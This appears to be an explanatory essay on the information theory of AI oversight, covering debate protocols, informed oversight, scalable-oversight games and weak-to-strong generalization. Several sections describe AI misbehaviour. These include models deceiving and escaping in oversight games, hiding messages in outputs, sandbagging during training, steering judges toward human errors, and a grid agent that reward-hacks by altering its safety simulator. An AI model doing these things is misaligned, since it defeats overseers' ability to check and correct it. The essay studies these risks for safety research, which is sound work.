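Suppose an agent draws up a timetable for 10,000 exams, and the timetable has a complexity of 50,000 bits given the list of who is taking each exam. A 1,000-bit overseer with the same list cannot have given that timetable a probability of more than about 2^−49,000. This coding bound applies to each timetable separately. A short program can still check that no student has two exams at once, because it only has to detect clashes.

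### What a proof adds

If a theory T can prove a claim A, an overseer with unlimited time doesn't need the agent's proof. The overseer could go through every possible proof in order of length and stop at the first one that proves A. If π is that proof, then

K(π | A, T) = O(1)

The agent may offer a different proof, but any extra information in it doesn't make A more certain. The agent's proof does save the overseer time. If the shortest proof is 10,000 bits long, the search could involve about 2^10,000 candidates, while checking the agent's proof might take a fraction of a second. An agent that names the two prime factors of a 2,048-bit number saves the overseer over 100 million years of computing. The agent cannot help in this way with a true claim that the theory cannot prove.

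An agent can also report facts about the world that the overseer could never have worked out from unrelated evidence, such as that a server failed at 3:14 a.m. The report supplies new bits, but a false report can be just as long as a true one, so the overseer must either trust the agent or test what it reports. The overseer can easily test a password by trying it on the file, but may have no way to test the agent's description of what happened in a room with no cameras.

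### Questioning one prover

In complexity theory, a *prover* tries to establish a claim and a *verifier* checks it. A verifier who can ask unpredictable questions may be able to confirm claims that they could not confirm by reading a written argument.

Suppose a friend tells a colour-blind person that two balls have different colours. The colour-blind person holds the balls behind their back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the balls are identical, the friend can only guess, and has about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, the colour-blind person can therefore be almost certain that the balls differ, without seeing the difference.

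In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that a fast verifier who questions a single all-powerful prover in this way can decide every problem in *PSPACE*. These are the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponential time. They include working out who wins many kinds of board game with perfect play.

This theorem is less useful for overseeing AI than it looks. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) explains that it no longer holds if the computation being checked relies on human judgement as a black box. Shamir's method turns every step of a computation into algebra, and there is no known way to do this for a step such as "ask a person whether this summary is fair".

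### Two provers who disagree

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. Each debater tries to expose errors in the other's case, and they narrow their disagreement until it is small enough for the judge to settle directly. If the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial time can again decide every problem in PSPACE. Debate can also handle questions that depend on human judgement, because the judge can settle the last disputed step.

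Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, ask how much of a debate the judge has to read. In their method, one debater, Alice, writes out every step of a calculation. The other, Bob, points to a step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the calculation is a circuit of s logic gates, the judge reads log₂ s bits to identify Bob's gate and three more for the gate's output and two inputs. For a circuit of 2^40 gates, about a trillion, the judge reads 43 bits.

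Debates of this kind can provably settle every problem in PSPACE with a judge who reads only O(log n) bits, where n is the length of the question. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge must read at least log n bits. This is because a judge who reads at most ℓ bits in any one debate can consult at most 2^ℓ different bits across all possible debates, which must include all n bits of the question.

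The judge in the 43-bit example learns almost nothing about the rest of the calculation. Their confidence in Alice's answer comes from the assumption that Bob would have found any mistake, which is safe if Bob is all-powerful but not if he is a real AI system.

### Errors that neither debater can find

In 2020 Beth Barnes described how a debate can go wrong if the debaters have limited computing time. Suppose N is the product of two large primes, but Alice says N is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor of N. Bob can run a fast test showing that N is not prime, so he knows at least one of these claims is false. To say which one, he would have to find a range that contains a factor, and if he could keep doing that for smaller and smaller ranges, he could factor N. Alice does not know where the error is either. Barnes called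 this the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and it also arose unplanned in experiments.

In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras avoided the problem with *doubly-efficient debate*. Alice must write out a complete argument that a person could check step by step, but the judge checks only a small part of it. An honest debater can then win with a reasonable amount of computation. Alice could not use her argument about N, because she would have to rule out every possible factor individually.

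The drawback is that many good answers have no complete argument of manageable length. A programmer might write excellent code but be unable to justify every line in enough detail to answer every possible criticism in advance.

### Betting on where the error is

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, go back to splitting claims into smaller ones, but no longer require Bob to find the error. He only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true. The debate runs as follows:

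1. Alice answers a yes/no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice splits the claim under discussion into q smaller claims that together settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims.
4. Alice chooses one of them to pursue, and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 with the chosen claim until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

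Alice loses if she names the wrong direction for Bob's error, and otherwise earns more the larger the error is. Until the final round, the rules measure Bob's error by comparing his probability for a claim with what his probabilities for its parts imply. The stakes rise each round so that Bob cannot profit by lying early on and becoming honest just before the human judgement.

Suppose Alice again claims that N is prime, and splits the possible factors into 100 ranges. Bob says that exactly one range contains the smaller factor, and that all the ranges are equally likely. He therefore gives a 99% chance to each of Alice's claims that a particular range contains no factor, while remaining certain that N is not prime. Whichever range Alice picks probably contains no factor, so Bob's probability is wrong by only one percentage point. If she splits that range in the same way, his next error will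 be at most a hundredth of a point. Because Alice cannot find Bob's larger error, she can earn very little from it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's average reward low even when her argument is deliberately obscure. To do this, he needs more computing power than she has, by a factor that includes q·2^(3q), where q is the number of parts she splits each claim into. This term is 128 when q is 2 but over ten billion when q is 10, so q has to be small.

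To win reliably, an honest Alice must also be able to answer every smaller claim that comes up, and her argument must be *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. If Alice is right but has only an unstable argument, she may lose. A good answer then goes unrecognised, which is a safer mistake than accepting a bad one.

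An earlier version of the theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the mistake, and the July 2026 version lists them as authors.

### Why fragile arguments are expensive to check

Suppose a claim about a drug is true if most of the 90 studies on it support the claim, and 60 of them appear to. At least 15 of the 60 would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If each study has a 5% chance of being wrong, the expected number of errors among the 60 is three. The chance of 15 or more errors is therefore at most three divided by 15, or 20%, however the errors are related. That is four times the chance that any one study is wrong, so the argument is 4-stable.

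*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses the same property in a simpler protocol. Alice now states which of the smaller claims are true. Bob can either show that her argument is too fragile, in which case she loses, or choose one of her claims to pursue. If she is wrong about the majority, at least 15 of the 60 studies she relies on do not support the claim, so even if Bob does not know where the errors are, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding one by picking a study at random from the 60. If she had relied on only 46 of the 90 studies, a single error could have overturned her conclusion, and Bob might have had to check all 46.

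In a debate with d levels, each ρ-stable, Bob has at least a 1 in ρ^d chance of reaching an error if the answer is false. If each claim splits into 90 at each of three levels, there are 729,000 claims at the bottom. If every level is 4-stable, each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false answer, and 293 debates are enough to expose it with 99% confidence. A person has to judge only one claim in each debate.

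This protocol works for the same problems as prover-estimator debate, but its guarantee holds for every individual question, not just on average over many questions. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas in prover-estimator debate Bob's best strategy can depend on Alice's in complicated ways. Li and colleagues expect this to make training easier.

The new protocol doesn't help with a long mathematical proof, because every step has to be right. If Alice repeatedly splits a proof of about a million steps in half, each of the 20 levels has a ρ of 2, and Bob's chance of reaching a single bad step is one in 2^20, or about one in a million, so he might as well check the whole proof. The judge who read 43 bits avoided this problem only because an all-powerful Bob did the searching.

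Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box. On any question whose best decomposition has a sensitivity of ρ at each of d levels, finding an error takes on the order of ρ^d human judgements. Any further improvement must use some regularity in how people judge.

### When the judge is wrong

All these guarantees assume that the person who settles the last claim gets it right. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems, includes the risk that a debater might steer towards questions that people systematically get wrong. Repeating the debate would not help, because people would make the same mistake each time.

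UK AISI also warns that an AI system could present many pieces of evidence that look independent but come from one source. If each of the 60 drug studies has a 5% chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, the chance that 15 or more are wrong is less than one in a million. If the errors are not independent, that chance could be as high as 20%. A judge who cannot tell which case applies should not be much more than 80% confident that fewer than 15 are wrong.

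Most real arguments also contain at least one unstable step, such as restating a vague question precisely, where a single mistake can invalidate everything that follows. A debater might also hold back its best answers during training so that training does not reinforce them.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters who honestly stick to their task can still reveal information in the transcript that they should have kept private.

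### What the agent knows and the overseer does not

In debate, Bob's job is to raise problems that the judge would miss. Arbital's *Informed oversight* considers an overseer who has no such help and rewards an agent for the quality of its output. The agent may know something about the output that the overseer cannot recover. This can happen even if the overseer is more intelligent, because the agent, while producing the output, may have had thoughts that never occurred to the overseer.

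Suppose an agent solves a large Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions, and gives the overseer only part of its solution. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but most of the solutions it finds will not match the agent's. The overseer therefore cannot easily tell whether the agent's part belongs to any complete solution.

Here the overseer can reward the agent for revealing the rest. It is harder to reward an agent for producing a picture of a cat that does *not* contain a hidden message. According to a comment on Arbital's page, there may be a short proof that an output is bad, but no short proof that it is good. An agent that has hidden a long message using a short key could prove this by revealing the key, but an agent that has hidden nothing has no key to reveal.

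With unlimited time, the overseer could try every short key. But if the key is as long as the message, trying every key would fail, because for any message of that length, some key appears to extract it from the picture. The overseer then lacks information as well as time. A second debater would have the same problem unless it knew something about what the first had done.

One proposed solution is to let the overseer see the agent's thoughts as well as its output, but the overseer would have to understand how the agent thinks. For the cat picture, the overseer could require the agent to use a provably random process. According to Arbital, this probably would not work for very different problems.

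### The cost of agreeing on what is good

Even if an agent hides nothing, people and AI systems may need to communicate a great deal before they agree on what they want. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, calculates how much. His model has N agents, some of them human, and M objectives. Each objective gives a score from 0 to 1 to each of a task's D possible states. The agents start with different beliefs and exchange messages until, with probability at least 1 − δ, their expected scores on every objective are within ε of one another.

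In the worst case, the number of bits they must exchange grows at least in proportion to

M N² log(1/ε)

The logarithm is roughly the number of bits needed to state a score to within ε, about 6.6 bits when ε is 0.01. Each pair of agents may have to agree on each objective separately, so doubling the number of objectives doubles the bound, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. If the AI systems have to agree with a fixed group of people but not with one another, the bound grows in proportion to N instead.

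The bound holds for agents with unlimited computing power. With further assumptions about how the agents communicate, it rises to the order of MN²D. D can be enormous, since a task with 100 yes/no features has 2^100 states. Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that two agents who share a prior can agree after about 1/(δε²) messages, however many states there are. Nayebi doesn't assume a shared prior, because people and AI systems are unlikely to have one.

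Limited computing power makes the problem harder. For agents that learn about a task by sampling it, the computation needed can grow exponentially with D if rare states matter. Nayebi concludes that *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns rewards in ways its designers did not intend, is inevitable somewhere in a large enough task space, because any limited sample will miss some rare but harmful states. The result does not show that a particular agent will find and exploit them.

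He thinks alignment takes much less work if people choose a few objectives they can agree on and concentrate on the states where mistakes would be dangerous. A coding agent, for example, needs to write working, well-documented code but doesn't need a complete theory of morality. People with very different values might also agree that an agent should be willing to let humans correct it or turn it off.

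Some of the communication may also have happened already, because a language model learns a lot about what people value from its training text. If its developers then only need to indicate which of those values to follow, the remaining exchange could be fairly short, even though the total number of bits is no smaller.

These bounds are separate from the complexity gap. Two agents of 1,000 bits each have no complexity gap, but could start with such different beliefs that they need a long exchange. A billion-bit agent and a 1,000-bit overseer who already agree about an objective need no exchange.

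### Oversight games

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as the difference in ability between the overseer and the model it oversees grows. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to deceive or escape and the other tries to stop it. They compared each model's skill in each game with its general Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. A difference of 400 Elo points means the stronger side should win about 91% of the time.

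They used the results to estimate how often *nested oversight* would succeed. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still, and every step has to work. These are the estimates for a total difference of 400 points, using the best number of steps for each game:

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
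| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time, while a random player almost never wins the other games. The estimates fall further as the difference in ability grows.

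The trends within each game are more encouraging. In the main debate experiment, more capable judges did better, and more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, stronger models gained more as attackers than as defenders, but this was because they produced working backdoors more often, and those backdoors were no harder to spot.

The experiments used models that are now well behind the best, and these models were told to be deceptive instead of being trained to be. The nested estimates also assume that a failure at one step doesn't affect the next.

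Elo ratings measure skill without separating it into information and time. Some of the games include a gap in information. The villagers in Mafia do not know who the enemy is, and in some of the debates the judge cannot see the article under discussion. But this disadvantage is the same for every pair of models, so it does not explain why some do better than others. In Backdoor Code, the overseer has the whole program and needs only the skill and time to analyse it.

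### Judging safety research

If AI systems take over more safety research, someone will have to judge whether their ideas are good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can do this. Baig et al. used Claude Opus 4.6 to write research proposals and asked experienced AI safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals whose scores are at least two points apart, and it includes only scores that the researchers were strongly confident in.

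Claude Fable 5 scored highest, choosing the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would choose it 77% of the time. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, and almost all the scores were within two standard deviations of chance. Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, the models may have given too much weight to how closely each proposal matched it.

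Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. This suggests that general ability does not guarantee good judgement about research, but the small number of pairs makes it hard to be sure.

*TASTE* measures skill at judging, not the effect of a gap in information. The judge and the researchers see the same proposals, and the model that wrote them is weaker than the best models that judged them. Limited time may have affected the results. One reader objected that neither side had enough resources to reach a considered opinion, and some of the researchers' disagreements came from misreading a proposal. The test also treats the researchers' preferences as correct. Nobody carried out the proposed projects to see which was better, so a model that disagreed with the researchers may sometimes have been right.

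## Weak supervisors training stronger models

Even a judge who is often wrong might be able to train a stronger model, if the model learns what the judge is looking for and not the judge's mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with a small model in place of the human judge:

1. They trained the small model, the supervisor, on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly.
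2. They trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels alone.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well the student could have done.

They scored each student by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where the ceiling is the result from step 3. In a test on recognising images, for example, the supervisor was right 56.6% of the time, the student 64.2% and the ceiling model 74.9%. The student therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 percentage points, or about 42%.

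The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times the pretraining compute of the smallest.

| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary training | Best simple improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | About half, for GPT-4 with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 | Nearly 80%, by rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
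| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the two models were close in size | Higher, by training models of intermediate size in turn |
| Predicting which ChatGPT reply people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | 10 to 20 percentage points more, by first training the student on the replies without the preferences |

The student did worst at predicting people's preferences, the task that most resembles real oversight, since developers use models of those preferences to train chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably work poorly for models much more capable than people. Later theory still starts from this experiment, although the models it used are now far behind the best.

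### Where the extra accuracy comes from

The student seems to end up with more information about the correct answers than its labels contained. This doesn't break the law of information non-growth, because the law applies to everything the student has, including its pretraining. A model that can write complicated code probably also represents whether the code does what the user asked. The labels then only have to indicate which of the model's existing representations the supervisor wants.

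Suppose pretraining has given the student 2^20 yes/no concepts, about a million, and any of them might be the right one. Picking one takes 20 bits. If the supervisor is right 75% of the time and its errors are independent, each label carries

1 − H(0.25) ≈ 0.19 bits

where H(0.25), about 0.81 bits, is the uncertainty over whether the label is wrong. The student therefore needs at least 106 labels. If any two concepts give different answers on half of all inputs, 267 labels are enough to pick the right one with 99% confidence, by choosing the concept that agrees with the most labels. The student will then be right every time, although a quarter of its labels were wrong. A student that had to learn a million-bit concept from scratch would need at least 5.3 million such labels.

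A student can learn even from very poor labels. A supervisor that is right 51% of the time provides about 0.0003 bits per label, so choosing among the million concepts would take at least 69,000 labels. In a simplified mathematical model where labels are close to random guesses, Wu and Sahai (2025) proved that the student can go from guessing to near-perfect accuracy as the conditions change.

Some of the students' success may have come from a flaw in the test, because the pretraining text probably included human answers to questions much like the ones in the language tasks. The image test avoids this problem because the student's pretraining used pictures without labels, and the student still recovered 42% of the gap.

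*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a student can also beat its teacher without any pretraining, just by being larger. This doesn't break the law either, because greater accuracy doesn't require more information. The 267 labels together already determine the right concept, so a student can remove their errors without adding to the information they contain.

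### Gain and misfit

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found a formula for how much a student must improve on its supervisor. Let E be the average squared difference between two sets of predictions. Then

E(student, truth) ≤ E(supervisor, truth) − E(student, supervisor)

The last term is the *misfit*, the error that remains after the student fits the labels as well as it can. If the supervisor's error is 0.25 and the misfit is 0.09, the student's error is at most 0.16.

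The proof treats each possible set of predictions as a point and E as the squared distance between points. The student can reach only some of these points, and the theorem assumes that they include the truth and form a *convex* region, meaning that any average of two reachable points is also reachable. Training moves the student to the reachable point nearest the supervisor. At that point, the lines to the supervisor and to the truth form an angle of at least 90 degrees, because otherwise the student could get closer to the supervisor by moving slightly towards the truth. In a triangle with such an angle, the square of the longest side is at least the sum of the squares of the other two, which gives the formula.

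The misfit therefore measures the errors that the student cannot copy. If the student can fit the labels perfectly, the misfit is zero and the theorem does not guarantee any gain. A large misfit indicates a gain only if the student has fitted the labels as well as it can, because a student that ignored the labels would also have a large misfit.

The region is convex if training adjusts only the last layer of a network, but usually not if it adjusts every layer. Charikar and colleagues also allow for a student that can only approximate the truth and sees a limited number of labels, which adds error terms to the bound. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the formula to other measures of error, including the log loss that developers use to train classifiers. It also partly removes the need for convexity by averaging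 k strong models, which adds an error that shrinks to zero as k grows.

The misfit also sets an upper limit on the gain. In the example, the supervisor is √0.25 = 0.5 from the truth, and the student is √0.09 = 0.3 from the supervisor. The student is therefore at least 0.2 from the truth, so its error is at least 0.04. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a similar limit for classifiers, where the student's error differs from the supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement.

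Training on the supervisor's labels, however, reduces the disagreement that the gain depends on. *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (Yao, Xu et al., 2025) shows that a student that fits unlimited weak labels perfectly performs no better than its supervisor.

### Stopping in time

Burns and colleagues saw this happen. When the supervisor was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy on the preference task often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training examples. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have recovered about 5 more percentage points of the gap on that task and 15 on the language tasks. But finding the peak requires correct answers, which a real overseer of a superhuman model would not have.

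In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) explain why stopping training early helps in the kind of network that Medvedev and colleagues studied. These networks have one layer of fixed random weights and one trained layer. The teacher has a limited number of units and learns from correct answers, so all its error comes from its size. The student has an unlimited number of units and learns only from the teacher.

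The student learns smooth, simple patterns first and finely detailed ones much later. If the truth is a simple pattern, the student learns it before it learns most of the teacher's errors, which are in the fine detail. At the right stopping time, the student's error is roughly the square of the teacher's, on a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1. A teacher with an error of 0.01 could produce a student with an error of around 0.0001. No stopping time can do better than the square, and a student that never stops training reproduces the teacher exactly. The result for these networks relies on an approximation that Oliveira and Paquette checked by simulation but did not prove. If the truth mixes simple and complicated patterns, the best stopping times for them can conflict, and the gain may be smaller.

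The student in this model starts with no knowledge of the task but has a built-in bias toward simple patterns. It would do badly if the truth depended on fine detail and the teacher's errors followed a simple pattern.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies networks that can learn new features. Suppose the task is to recognise dogs, and the supervisor can recognise a dog's face but not its tail, so it can only guess when a picture shows just a tail. Many pictures show both, and the supervisor labels those correctly because of the face. A stronger student can learn from them that the tail also indicates a dog, and can then correct the supervisor's guesses on the tail-only pictures. With plenty of data, the student reaches almost zero error while still disagreeing with many of its training labels. In experiments, training the student until it matched every label brought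 its error back to about the supervisor's.

A supervisor's complete blind spots are harder to overcome. If no picture showed a face and a tail together, the labels would contain no information about tails. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds that in linear regression, what the teacher cannot represent limits how well the student can perform, and that matching the teacher may even keep the student from learning things it otherwise could.

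### What the student inherits

A supervisor's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well it will teach. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, make this exact for students that are linear in their labels, such as a network in which training adjusts only the last layer. They split the supervisor's error into a part the student can represent, which it inherits in full, and a part it cannot represent, which it filters out. In the simplest case,

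student's error = A + inherited error

gain over the supervisor = filtered error − A

where A is the error the student would have even with perfect labels. In one of their examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in each of two situations. The student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether it can represent the supervisors' largest error.

The overseer cannot tell from the labels, however many there are, whether a student will be better or worse than the supervisor it was trained on. Li and Cai construct two situations with identical inputs and identical labels from every supervisor. Training on the first supervisor's labels makes the student better than that supervisor in one situation and worse in the other. Any method that uses only the labels will misjudge whether the student improves on the supervisor at least half the time in one of the two situations.

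A few correct labels can be enough for the overseer to decide how much weight to give each of m supervisors, because this requires estimating at most m − 1 unknown quantities, however complex the student is.

A student can inherit overconfidence too. Yao, Yang and colleagues measure *calibration error*, the average difference between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, on a scale from 0 to 2. If d is the average divergence between the supervisor's predictions and the student's, measured with natural logarithms, their calibration errors differ by at most

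2√(1 − e^(−d))

When d is 0.01, this is about 0.2. A student that closely imitates a badly calibrated supervisor must therefore be badly calibrated too. An overseer who adopted the student's probabilities would inherit the supervisor's overconfidence, which would seem more credible coming from a more capable model.

### Learning the truth or learning the supervisor

The gains above depend on the labels having errors that the student cannot reproduce or has not yet learned. Burns and colleagues tested how much this matters by using sets of labels that were equally accurate but had different kinds of error. The student became much more accurate than its labels when the errors were random, but hardly more accurate when the labels came from a simple model that used some of the student's own features, which the student could copy exactly.

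Suppose a human supervisor is right about 75% of the time but makes the same mistake whenever the same situation comes up, such as approving any software change that comes with a long explanation. The student could treat the labels as the truth with random errors, or as a record of what the supervisor would say. The number of bits it takes to describe n labels is then about

- K(truth) + 0.81n, if the student learns the truth
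- K(supervisor), if the student learns to imitate the supervisor

where both complexities are measured given what the student already knows. The 0.81 is the cost of recording which labels are wrong, and a perfect imitator doesn't pay it. If the supervisor's way of judging takes 10,000 more bits to describe than the truth does, imitation becomes the shorter description after about 12,300 labels. Collecting more labels from the same supervisor only makes it more attractive. With random errors, imitation has no such advantage, because knowing the supervisor doesn't help to predict them.

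Training might favor a model that imitates human answers over one that answers honestly, even if every label is correct. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a post about work with Paul Christiano, compares two models that share the same internal picture of the world. One answers honestly by translating its internal statements into English. The other looks up its own prediction of what a person would say and repeats it. The honest model needs a complete translation, while the imitator only has to find one kind of prediction, which may take far fewer bits.

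One objection is that a picture of the world that includes people must already contain a lot of information about English, which the honest model could reuse. The post calls this very plausible but not certain. If the model represents people as collections of neurons, their language may be hard to extract. If it represents how they reason, including their mistakes, the easiest translation to extract may repeat those mistakes.

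Christiano had proposed a training method that would favour the honest model by requiring the two kinds of answer to agree, so that the information about English would have to be specified only once. The post tries to repair this proposal and finds many ways a model could get around it. In one version, the answers have to agree only on questions that a person would understand. A model can satisfy this requirement by representing people as understanding nothing, which the post calls basically fatal to that version.

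Another objection is that a student may need to be much stronger than its supervisor to imitate it faithfully. *weak to strong generalization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares this to emulating an old video game console, which takes a computer much more powerful than the original. A student that is only somewhat stronger than its supervisor may have to treat the supervisor's errors as noise. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to copy them.

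That finding may not carry over to human supervisors. The students' pretraining had not taught them to predict small language models, whereas a model trained on human writing has had a lot of practice predicting people. Burns and colleagues expect this to make it easier for future models to imitate their supervisors, so their results may be too optimistic.

Finally, training does not search for the shortest description. It uses a limited number of labels and stops after a limited time, so the student may settle on giving true answers before imitating the supervisor becomes the better strategy. The calculation shows which way further training pushes the student, but not what the student will have learned when training stops.

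The overseer can discourage the student from copying its errors. Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers made it copy fewer errors, sometimes even when they were easy to copy, but this would equally strengthen any mistaken belief the student already had. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes giving the model a description of its evaluator during training, including the evaluator's flaws, and a description of an ideal evaluator once it is in use. For this to work, the model would have to infer correctly how the ideal evaluator would judge, without having been trained on that evaluator's judgments. Better labels, such as those from a well-run debate, would also help. The most useful are correct labels on cases the supervisor normally gets wrong, because these directly penalize imitating the supervisor.

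### How much information a safe objective needs

In the 20-bit example, the supervisor wants one particular thing out of a million that the student already represents. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information an objective must contain for a very capable agent to pursue it safely. They consider *consequentialist* objectives, which score outcomes and not the actions that led to them.

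One example is an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective rewards it for having few outages and for passing safety simulations. Most outages happen because equipment shuts itself down when a sensor reading is too high, so the agent raises the shutdown limits and changes the simulator so that the software still passes. An agent that took random actions would be far less dangerous, because it would be unlikely to get any change accepted.

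Let r be what the designer really wants, scored from −1 to 1, and let r̂ be the objective that the designer gives the agent. Their main theorem is that the agent's average result can reach a safety threshold V only if

I(r : r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V, b)

The information here is Shannon's, an average over the things the designer might want. The other two quantities are:

- **p**, the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might find itself in. The theorem uses the outcome for which this chance is highest.
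- **b**, a number slightly above the average result of expertly pursuing an unrelated objective, which Marklund and colleagues expect to be close to zero. D(V, b) is the average excess loss, in bits, from predicting an event of probability V as if its probability were b.

The designer does not know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so the objective has to cover about 1/p acceptable outcomes, and identifying each one takes some information.

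Suppose V is 0.5, b is 0.001 and p is one in a billion. D(V, b) is about 4 bits, so the objective must contain about 4 billion bits about what the designer wants. At 0.19 bits per label, that would take at least 21 billion labels. Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger figures for a coding agent, perhaps terabytes for each of millions or billions of outcomes. But D(V, b) grows only with the logarithm of 1/b, so b would have to be below about 2^−8,000,000,000,000 for D(V, b) to reach a terabyte.

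The theorem needs several conditions:

- The designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment.
- The agent then finds the best possible way to pursue it.
- Which outcomes are possible has nothing to do with which are good.
- Knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other.

The last condition is the least realistic, since someone who knows that deleting the payment records on Monday is bad can work out that deleting them on Tuesday is bad too. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups and every outcome in a group is equally good. Here p is the chance of reaching some outcome in a group. They argue that this chance may be no higher than the chance of reaching a single outcome, but their argument assumes that the outcomes in a group are either all possible or all impossible. If a capable agent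 can nearly always reach some member of each group, p is close to 1 and the 4 billion bits in the example shrink to about 4. The size of the bound therefore depends mostly on how well knowledge about some outcomes carries over to others.

### Can pretraining supply the bits?

The theorem counts all the information the agent gets about what the designer wants, whatever the source. If the agent's pretraining text contains most of it, the labels only have to supply the rest. The complexity gap similarly shrinks when the overseer and the agent share background knowledge.

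Text could easily hold 4 billion bits. At Kolmogorov's figure of roughly one bit per character, that fills about 8,000 books of 500,000 characters each. Only part of what people write is about what they value, but far more than that many books exist. No amount of human writing could supply a billion terabytes.

The amount of text matters less than what it covers. People have written mostly about outcomes they have experienced or imagined, but a very capable agent might find outcomes that nobody has thought of. If the theorem's last condition held exactly, everything written about familiar outcomes would be useless for judging unfamiliar ones. But if people's values follow general principles that a model can learn from text, a modest amount of text could be enough.

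The labels would also have to distinguish what people value from other things the model has learned from text, such as what people say, what they approve of and how they can be fooled. Picking out one of these might take only 20 bits, but labels from a supervisor with systematic errors could pick out the wrong one. The objective would then contain billions of bits of information about people and still be unsafe to pursue without limit.

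Designers can also avoid the theorem's conditions. Marklund and colleagues prove that even an objective with very little information can be useful if the agent is not too capable. Under a mild assumption, an agent with such an objective does better than an uninformed one at some level of optimisation. Developers already limit optimisation by stopping training early or by penalising a model for moving too far from its pretrained behaviour, though this makes the model somewhat less useful. Designers could also keep correcting the objective while the agent works, so that the objective only has to cover outcomes that come within the agent's reach.
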